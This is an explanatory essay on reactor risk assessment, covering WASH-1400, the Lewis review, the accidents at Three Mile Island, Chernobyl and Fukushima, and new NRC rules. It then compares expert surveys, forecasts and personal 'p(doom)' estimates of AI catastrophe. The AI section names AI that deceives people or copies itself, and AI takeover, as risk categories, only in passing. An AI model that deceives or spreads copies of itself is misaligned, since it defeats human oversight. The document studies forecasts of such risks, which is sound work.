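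The ordinary failure data were uncertain too. *Book Review* reports that the error bands commonly extended a factor of three to ten above or below the best estimate. Analysts usually assume that such errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under that assumption, if an analyst multiplies three numbers with independent errors, each uncertain by a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, without counting the uncertainty from accidents nobody thought to include.

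### What the study found

The August 1974 draft put the probability of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 60 times higher than the one in a million that Rasmussen had given the commissioners 15 months earlier. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have a melt about every 17 years. According to *Book Review*, the final report of October 1975 gave a figure of 1 in 20,000 for core damage.

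The study found that the main contributors to risk were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. Large pipe breaks, which designers had spent years and a great deal of money guarding against, contributed much less. General Electric had been right to complain in the 1960s that design-basis accidents overlooked small mishaps, although its own figure for shutdown failures was not credible. The study also found that losing all electrical power could lead to a serious accident at a plant, but the NRC didn't issue a rule on such losses until 1988.

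WASH-1400 found that most core melts would harm few people outside the plant, whereas opponents had been assuming, according to a physicist whom Bartel quotes, that every melt would contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, a page from a Canadian campaign group, gives the study's worst case as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness. The number of prompt deaths is almost the same as the 3,400 deaths estimated in 1957, though the two estimates are for different reactors and were made by different methods. WASH-1400 reassured people because it gave a catastrophic accident a very small probability, although it did not rule one out.

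The NRC stated in the executive summary that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. According to a footnote, the comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident and so left out cancers that develop years later. Ray had told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Anyone can calculate the odds of a poker hand from the cards in the deck, which makes it a risk in Knight's terms. A reactor accident is an uncertainty in those terms, but Ray's comparison made its odds look as well understood as those of the poker hand.

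The study put the likelihood of a core melt far higher than its sponsors had hoped, so they clearly did not dictate the result. They had more influence on the presentation. The summary, the part most people were likely to read, grew out of the comparisons Ramey had asked for.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked both the calculations and the summary. In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall, whose committee had examined the report, told the NRC that it gave a misleading impression of certainty and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. They reported in September 1978.

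Lewis's group strongly supported the method. It credited WASH-1400 with making the study of reactor safety more rational, tracing many of the ways an accident could unfold, and showing how to calculate the risk of an accident sequence where data existed. It praised fault trees and thought regulators were giving too little attention to the small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors that WASH-1400 had identified.

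The Lewis review did not accept the precision of WASH-1400's numbers. It found that the study had understated its uncertainties and examined only two reactors in detail. The study's model of how weather spreads radioactivity was doubtful, and it assumed that people would evacuate more efficiently than they probably would. It also had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and it considered only accidents at full power. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the agency's blog, adds that the reviewers called some of the calculations "indefensible" and complained of the summary's "soothing tones". Lewis told the NRC in early 1979 that the uncertainties were too large for the study to support any useful statement about the safety of civilian reactors.

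These conclusions are compatible, because an analyst can learn which accidents matter most without knowing how likely any of them is. If every probability in the worked example were ten times too low, the small leak would still cause far more meltdowns than the large break. An analyst who left out fires could still miss the worst sequence, and errors of different sizes in different branches could change the order. But ranking accidents requires less accurate data than supporting a claim that reactors are 10,000 times safer than other hazards.

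In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400 and warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute figures, while acknowledging that the study offered important insights. Newspapers reported that the agency had disowned the report. Tom Murley, whose notebook is the source for much of Wellock's history, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff". Levine, by then the NRC's director of research, worked to fill the gaps the reviewers had found through studies of earthquakes, fires and human reliability. Most of these studies began only after March 1979, when a stuck valve and confused operators at Three Mile Island caused the kind of small-leak accident that WASH-1400 had ranked among the most important.

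## Reactor accidents and operating experience compared with the estimates

Three accidents have melted the cores of large power reactors since the Lewis review: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. With these accidents, we can check separately whether earlier analysts listed the right sequences of failures and whether they estimated their frequency correctly.

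### A small leak at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing decay heat. The backup pumps did not deliver water either, which Bartel traces to an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it stuck open and cooling water drained through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed.

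Emergency pumps began to replace the lost water, but the operators cut them back because an instrument reading led them to believe that the system was too full. Within about an hour, steam was shaking the main coolant pumps, and the operators began to switch those off. More than two hours into the accident, someone recognised the leak and closed a backup valve, but the core was already overheating, and about half of it melted. The molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and little radioactivity reached the public.

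WASH-1400 had warned about small leaks and operator errors like these, but regulators had concentrated on the largest pipe break, which needs a different response. After a large break, the pressure collapses and automatic low-pressure pumps can flood the core. After a small leak, the pressure stays high, so smaller high-pressure pumps have to supply the water, and the operators have much more time to correct the problem or make it worse.

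WASH-1400's analysis did not match the accident exactly. It covered a pressurised-water reactor of another make, at Surry in Virginia, and Bartel notes that it had no sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they misread a meter. But it correctly predicted that the containment would hold in most core melts.

In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at low power and they found the leak in about 20 minutes, so an assessor who counted only disasters would not have recorded the event. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send plants new instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

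### What the assessments left out at Chernobyl and Fukushima

On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. They had disabled the emergency cooling, let the power fall too low, and then withdrawn nearly all the control rods to raise it again. Two features of the design made this extremely dangerous. More steam in the core increased the power, and when the rods were lowered, their graphite tips briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor, which had no Western-style containment building, exploded.

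In the 1970s, Americans argued about how often emergency shutdown would fail. At Chernobyl, pressing the shutdown button helped to cause the accident. An analyst who assumed that shutdown either works or doesn't would leave this possibility out of an event tree. Soviet engineers had noticed this effect of the control rod tips at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but nobody explained the danger to Chernobyl's operators. An international advisory group mainly blamed the operators in 1986, but put much more weight on the reactor's design in 1992.

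The Fukushima accident followed a scenario that analysts knew well. WASH-1400 had identified a total loss of power as a path to core damage. The earthquake of March 11, 2011 cut off outside power, the running reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of less than 6 metres. The plant lost nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. TEPCO's safety case did not include a tsunami large enough to cause a total loss of power, although its engineers had calculated in 2008 that one might reach 15.7 metres and managers had responded by asking for more study.

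Most PRAs also analysed one reactor at a time, so they left out common-cause failures like this flood, which disabled several reactors at once. Neighbouring reactors can need the same crews and equipment at the same time, and one can damage another. At Fukushima, hydrogen from Unit 3 leaked through shared pipes and blew up the Unit 4 building, whose reactor had no fuel in its core.

### The observed rate

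The International Atomic Energy Agency's count of operating experience has passed 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. With 20,000 as a round figure, the three accidents give a rate of

3 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year

Five reactors melted in those accidents, so the rate of damaged reactors is

5 ÷ 20,000 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year

With so few events, the true rate could be quite different. The 95 percent interval for three accidents runs from the rate at which three or more would have had only a 2.5 percent chance to the rate at which three or fewer would have. The result also depends on which reactors and events count:

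| What counts | Events | Reactor-years | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Same, plus four smaller fuel melts | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 4,900 to 1 in 1,200 |
| Accidents at light-water reactors | 2 | About 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 62,000 to 1 in 2,100 |
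| Three Mile Island alone, United States | 1 | About 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 158,000 to 1 in 720 |

The four smaller melts happened at Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966), Lucens in Switzerland (1969) and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980). The table is based on the assumption that light-water reactors, the most common type and cooled by ordinary water, account for three-quarters of the world's operating experience. The American total comes from the law firm Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026), which gives almost 4,000 years. The intervals for melted reactors are too narrow because the formula is meant for independent events, and one tsunami destroyed three of the five reactors.

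WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 implies an average of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. If that rate was right for the whole world, the chance of three or more accidents in that many reactor-years was 8 percent, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. Five or more independent meltdowns had only a 0.4 percent chance. The record is therefore grounds for rejecting the estimate only if each reactor is counted separately. Counting accidents is the better test of the frequency, since the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause, but counting reactors is a better guide to the harm.

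The final row supports neither side, because at WASH-1400's rate, American plants would have had an 18 percent chance of at least one meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years.

In 1990 the NRC published *Severe Accident Risks*, usually known as NUREG-1150, which used more than 15 years of new data to study five plants. Two of them, Surry and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, were the plants WASH-1400 had examined. Their estimated rates of core damage were roughly:

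| Plant | Failures inside the plant only | With fires and earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Surry | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Peach Bottom | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The right-hand column uses the higher of two sets of earthquake estimates. With the lower set, the figures are about 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 36,000. Peach Bottom's estimated risk is 22 times higher when fires and the higher earthquake estimates are included, and both right-hand figures are close to the observed worldwide rate. So whether accidents have been "more frequent than PRA predicted" depends a good deal on which PRA result someone quotes. A figure for internal failures alone should not be compared with a record that includes Fukushima.

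### Statistics, improvement and excuses

Because there have been few meltdowns, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette counted every nuclear accident that cost at least $20 million. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) lists 174 since 1946. The rate dropped after Chernobyl to between 0.002 and 0.003 per plant per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. But the costs have a very heavy tail. An accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times as rare, so each tenfold range of cost adds more to the expected loss than the one below it. Fukushima accounted for 60 percent of the total damage. Wheatley and his colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years.

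In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2016, Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting estimated that core-melt accidents occur about once every 3,700 reactor-years. With some 440 reactors running, that meant almost a 70 percent chance of another one within ten years. None occurred in that time. If their estimate was correct, there was a 30 percent chance of this, so it is weak evidence against the estimate.

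Defenders of PRA reply that pooling assigns the same accident rate to a Soviet reactor of 1986 and an American one of 2026. Plants do differ, as the ninefold gap between Surry and Peach Bottom in the first column shows, and they have changed over time. Operators trained more on simulators after Three Mile Island, and American plants bought portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. These are good reasons to expect a lower rate, but the record is still too short to confirm it. The world has accumulated roughly 6,300 reactor-years since Fukushima. The chance of no accident in that time is 39 percent at the old rate of 1 in 6,700 reactor-years, and 63 percent if the improvements have halved that rate.

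The sociologist John Downer argues in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that experts protect the credibility of reactor assessments by explaining each accident away. He describes four defences they use. They may say that the assessment didn't fail because it never covered an event like this one, or that the failure has no bearing on other plants because it happened to a different design or under a different regulator. They may also say that the assessment was sound but people broke the rules, or that it was flawed but engineers have now fixed it.

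Each defence can be true. Chernobyl's control rods had graphite tips, for example, and no American power plant has them. But if an assessor accepts a defence for every accident, the count falls to zero and no accident could ever be evidence against the estimate. The fourth defence is also weaker than it sounds. Fixing the cause of the last accident lowers the risk, but it gives little information about how many undiscovered causes remain, and the absolute frequency depends on those too.

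Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's review group, takes nearly the opposite view. Looking back after 40 years, he said that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right" (quoted by Bartel). The number of accidents gives this some support. But WASH-1400 dealt mainly with failures inside two American plants. One of the three accidents began with a tsunami in Japan and another with a Soviet design fault, so the WASH-1400 estimate may match the total for the wrong reasons.

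### Safety goals and core-damage frequency

In August 1986, four months after Chernobyl, the NRC adopted safety goals that compare reactors with other dangers, much as Chauncey Starr had proposed in 1969. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of a fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. The yearly chance of accidental death in the United States was about 5 in 10,000, and of death from cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the limits are

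Prompt death: 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

Cancer death: 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year

NUREG-1150 estimated the risk of prompt death near a typical pressurised-water reactor at 2 × 10⁻⁸, 25 times below the limit. The safety goals that set this limit count only deaths. Radiation from Fukushima caused no prompt deaths, so its three meltdowns would add nothing to the prompt-death measure, even though they emptied whole towns.

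Checking a plant against these goals requires a calculation that runs from pump failures to radiation doses downwind. Regulators more often stop at core-damage frequency, the yearly probability that the core is badly damaged, and use 1 in 10,000 as the benchmark. They also use a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for a large release of radioactive material before people have had time to leave.

The industry had its own reasons to use PRA. According to Bartel, it began a programme in 1981 to head off new rules on severe accidents, and by 1984 it had concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely and would release less radioactivity than earlier studies had calculated. In 1995 the NRC endorsed wider use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as methods and data allowed. PRA would be used alongside the older design rules and defence in depth, which means providing several independent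 layers of protection. Guidance in 1998 explained how owners could use PRA to justify changes to their plants.

Suppose a plant owner wants to test a pump less often, and the PRA shows core-damage frequency rising from 40 to 40.4 in a million. The regulator can call that a small change even if the estimate of 40 is wrong by a factor of three. Using a PRA this way is closer to what Lewis's group supported, but it fails if the model omits the accident that the change makes more likely.

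### The new American rules

In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and make safety assessments "focus on credible, realistic risks". Congress had already asked for one of the resulting rules, Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026 and gives companies an optional route to a reactor licence. Until then, measures of overall risk could inform decisions but were not formally required, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024).

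*§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* (eCFR) requires an applicant to do a PRA, another systematic risk evaluation, or a combination, and to update it at least every five years. The results help determine which accidents the applicant analyses and which equipment gets special treatment. The applicant must still analyse design-basis accidents using cautious assumptions and relying only on safety-grade equipment.

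According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), Part 53 drops the general design criteria for older reactors, a separate aircraft-crash assessment, and the automatic requirement to withstand any single failure, provided other protections make up for it. In *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), K&L Gates expects PRAs under the rule to cover accidents involving several reactor modules, addressing a gap that Fukushima exposed. The rule sets no fixed limit on overall risk. Applicants propose their own measures and targets, and the NRC decides whether to accept them.

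The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal of July 2026, would change the older licensing routes as well. It would define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events, and draft guidance would sort them by how often the first mishap occurs. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the agency's independent advisers, describes the cut-offs:

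| Frequency of the first mishap, per reactor-year | Analysis |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Design-basis: traditional cautious methods |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond design basis: realistic assumptions, and ordinary equipment counts if the mishap leaves it working |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not credible: no analysis unless another rule requires it |

Existing rules would still require analysis of a total loss of power and of a failed emergency shutdown. The NRC acknowledges that some other events could be excluded as non-credible. The definitions would bind only future applicants, though existing plants could adopt them.

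In the Malibu dispute, "credible" was a matter of wording. A number is better because people can check how an applicant arrived at it, but operating experience won't settle many cases. The first two cut-offs apply to the upper 95 percent limit on the frequency. By the 3/n rule, showing that a mishap happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years takes 30,000 reactor-years without one, which is more than the world has accumulated. Showing that it happens less than once in 1,000,000 takes 3 million. Geology provides a longer record for floods and earthquakes, but the figure for new equipment has to come from a model.

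The cut-offs also don't depend on how bad the outcome would be. A mishap expected once in 2 million years is excluded even if it would lead directly to a large release. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the approach overall but suggested adding limits on consequences within each category, an idea close to Farmer's curve. It also doubted that complying with the older rules automatically gives a new type of reactor adequate defence in depth, since those rules were based on experience with large light-water plants.

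Another part of the proposal would let owners make some changes without prior approval if core-damage frequency rises by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year and the total stays below 1 in 10,000. An increase of that size means one extra meltdown in 2 million reactor-years, so nobody could detect a mistake in the estimate from operating experience. The committee thought that decades of peer review had made existing plants' PRAs good enough for this purpose. It was less satisfied with the guidance on how owners should judge their remaining safety margins, and asked the NRC to audit early uses.

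Supporters argue that the old rules fit new designs badly. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* compares them to a law requiring every vehicle to have four wheels, which would exclude motorcycles. An NRC official quoted in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) called granting exemptions one by one "inherently inefficient". The agency expects the July proposal to save $1.86 billion. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned when the order came out that it would compromise the NRC's independence and make a serious accident more likely.

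Later measures affect who checks the analysis. In October the NRC issued a final rule that lets applicants rely on earlier Energy or War Department authorisations of a reactor design if they account for any differences in the commercial plant. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) carries the agency's November announcement of a rule that limits the advisory committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. That may free experts from routine work, but small leaks were routine in 1979, and a narrower review depends on someone recognising in advance which issues are significant. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) summarises a September proposal that would also grade earthquake requirements by risk.

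### The cost of being wrong

TEPCO underestimated the tsunami, and about 160,000 people left their homes. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation, clean-up and dismantling the plant at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion.

The response to the accident also killed people. Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths, mostly of elderly people, to the hardships that followed the disaster. That total includes deaths among people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all of them. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues provided better evidence in a 2013 study of residents of five nursing homes near the plant. The residents' death rate after evacuation was about 2.7 times the earlier rate, and it varied widely between homes, which suggests that how staff carried out the move mattered. The United Nations' scientific committee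 on radiation has found no documented health effects among residents of the area that it could attribute directly to radiation.

Evacuating some people may still have been right. Officials had to decide before they knew how much radioactivity would escape, and radiation doses were low partly because the wind carried much of it out to sea and partly because people had moved away. For frail patients, however, sheltering while staff arranged proper transport would probably have been safer than leaving at once.

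Japan then shut down its other reactors. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014. The figure depends on a statistical model of prices and winter mortality, but any account of the harm from overestimating reactor risk should include it. Expected-loss calculations for a reactor usually omit the harm caused by its replacement.

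How much to spend on prevention depends on how often such a large tsunami comes. Suppose a better-protected generator room would have prevented the whole 21.5 trillion yen loss. If a tsunami that size comes once in 1,000 years, the chance of one in 20 years is about 2 percent, and protection for that period is worth up to 430 billion yen. If it comes once in a million years, the protection is worth only 430 million yen, or about $4 million. When TEPCO's managers put off acting on the 15.7-metre calculation in 2008, they were treating the lower frequency as closer to the truth, or at least as safe to assume until the study was finished.

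## Expert surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Researchers can compare estimates of reactor risk with a short accident record. AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale people fear, so researchers who want a probability have to ask for opinions, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it polled experts for WASH-740. Estimates in recent surveys of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.3 percent to more than 20 percent, mostly because the surveys define catastrophe differently. But people who work on AI also disagree about the risk itself, and months of organised debate have barely changed their minds.

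### Two ways of asking experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the method in 1963, after using it to ask experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the extra rounds let people who misread a question correct their answers.

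*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in 37 countries, run from MIT and the University of Queensland between September and November 2025. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and accepted volunteers. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Experts assessed only the risk areas they said they knew about, so each area had between 34 and 163 raters. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks and rate their own specialty may be more worried than other experts.

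A forecasting panel asks the same people about a series of specific events, each with a deadline, so that the organisers can eventually score the answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one such panel, LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every month the institute surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists. It puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

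### What the Delphi experts predicted

The Delphi study covered 24 areas of risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each area, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The points each expert gave to the top level were their probability of a catastrophe. In a "business as usual" scenario, where governments and companies add no new safeguards, the average probability was at least 10 percent in 18 areas. It was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities (AI that can deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of itself, for example), 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 percent for the concentration of power. In a second scenario with cost-effective safeguards, the average stayed above 10 percent in five areas and was at least 5 percent in all of them.

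An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The Fukushima disaster would qualify on financial cost alone. The team initially set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Experts could apparently count gradual losses, such as those from fraud, as well as losses from a single disaster.

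The published averages therefore can't show which harms the experts had in mind. One person who put 20 points on the top level may have imagined a million deaths, another a very expensive cyberattack, and a third a lasting dictatorship. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions" and gave the full definition further down.

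Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability of a catastrophe in at least one of the 18 areas, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. If the areas were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If one event would count in every area, it could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single area.

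MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, says that most established frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That is surely right if the catastrophe means a million deaths, but much less obviously right if it means $100 billion in losses, about a thousandth of the world's annual output.

### How much the definitions explain

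In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive, or roughly 800 million, die within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.3 percent chance by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In the same survey, it asked about a much milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median probabilities by 2050 of 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public.

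| Survey | What counts | Deadline | Condition | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | Late 2030 | No new safeguards | 21.5% (mean) |
| Delphi, dangerous capabilities | Same | Late 2030 | Cost-effective safeguards | 12% (mean) |
| Panel | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | None | 0.3% (median) |
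| Panel | Same | 2030 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% (median) |
| Panel | Same | 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 1% (median) |
| Panel | Same | 2050 | None | 2% (median) |
| Panel | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% (median) |
| Panel | Same | 2031 | None | About 15% (calculated) |

The last row is approximate because it multiplies two median answers. The experts gave a 25% chance that the milder event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031, and 0.62 × 0.25 is about 0.15.

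The first Delphi figure is about 70 times the panel's figure for 2030. The deadlines are almost the same, so they explain almost none of this gap. The condition explains a factor of about two at most, since safeguards lower the Delphi figure from 21.5 to 12 percent. The definition matters much more: when the panel's event changes from the death of a tenth of humanity to 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the experts' probability for roughly the same period rises about fiftyfold. That increase somewhat overstates the effect of the definition, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than the Delphi study's million. But both surveys use $100 billion, and if the Delphi experts were thinking mainly of financial damage, the two groups broadly agree.

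Another survey also suggests that the Delphi figures are not mainly about mass death. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Even at the higher rate, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.985⁵, or about 7 percent. That figure covers only one route to disaster, though one of the most feared.

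Some of the remaining gap arises because the Delphi study reports means and the panel reports medians. If five experts answered 0, 1, 2, 20 and 60 percent, for example, the median would be 2 percent and the mean 16.6 percent. A mean gives the most worried experts much more influence, which is appropriate if they might know something the others don't, but not if they are simply alarmed. The Delphi study also recruited specialists in AI risk, while the panel includes economists and others who don't specialize in it.

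### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts by AI models as well. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) puts questions about catastrophe to four leading models and takes the median. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the answers were:

| Deadline | AI models | Panel experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
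| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050 the individual models ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra).

The Forecasting Research Institute argues that the models are worth listening to because of their general record, citing one that matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, similarly found no significant difference that summer between the ten best forecasting bots and ten professionals at the forecasting site Metaculus. These contests use questions that can be answered soon afterwards. The four AIRO models also come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were presumably trained on many published human forecasts, so their rough agreement with the panel only weakly confirms its forecasts.

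AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI advanced faster. When each model assumed progress near the top of its own expected range for the next six months, its forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. Models are known to be weak on conditional questions like this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions in the institute's tests about a year earlier.

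### Estimates with names attached

People in the AI industry call their personal estimate of the probability of an AI disaster "p(doom)". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some of them use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

In September 2026, just after a colleague resigned over similar fears, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered the current risk low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post accurately but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which shortens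 the forecast from ten years to about four.

Higher estimates followed. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told a summit on October 23 that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years, and that it "depends on what we do next". In November Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that developing AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that AI will disrupt people's normal lives within a year, "because you are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage". The AIRO models' estimate for the next 12 months was 0.01 percent, but for a much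 narrower event.

Company leaders' estimates are mostly older and vaguer. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to him a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Elon Musk's estimate is around 20 percent, with no time frame. Shendruk lists the estimate of OpenAI's Sam Altman only as above zero. Outside the large companies, the researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

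Differences in definition don't explain why Hubinger's estimate is higher than the panel's. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a tenth of humanity by 2050, so anyone who gives the first event more than a 10 percent chance must give the second at least as much. The panel's median for the second was 2 percent, or 5 percent if AI progresses rapidly. The condition Maxwell reports, that proper safeguards are missing, could narrow the gap, because a forecast under that condition can be higher than one for the world people actually expect. Even so, Hubinger and the median panel member seem to disagree substantially about the danger.

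### When the two sides argued

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could reduce this kind of disagreement. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about disasters. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. The institute offered participants money for persuading others.

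At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 percent or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The institute concluded in its report that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Later writers sometimes omit the difference between the groups. Saeri and colleagues, for example, cite the tournament for a risk of roughly 3 percent, which is only the AI experts' median.

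The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The institute traced much of the disagreement to differences in the groups' general views of how the world works.

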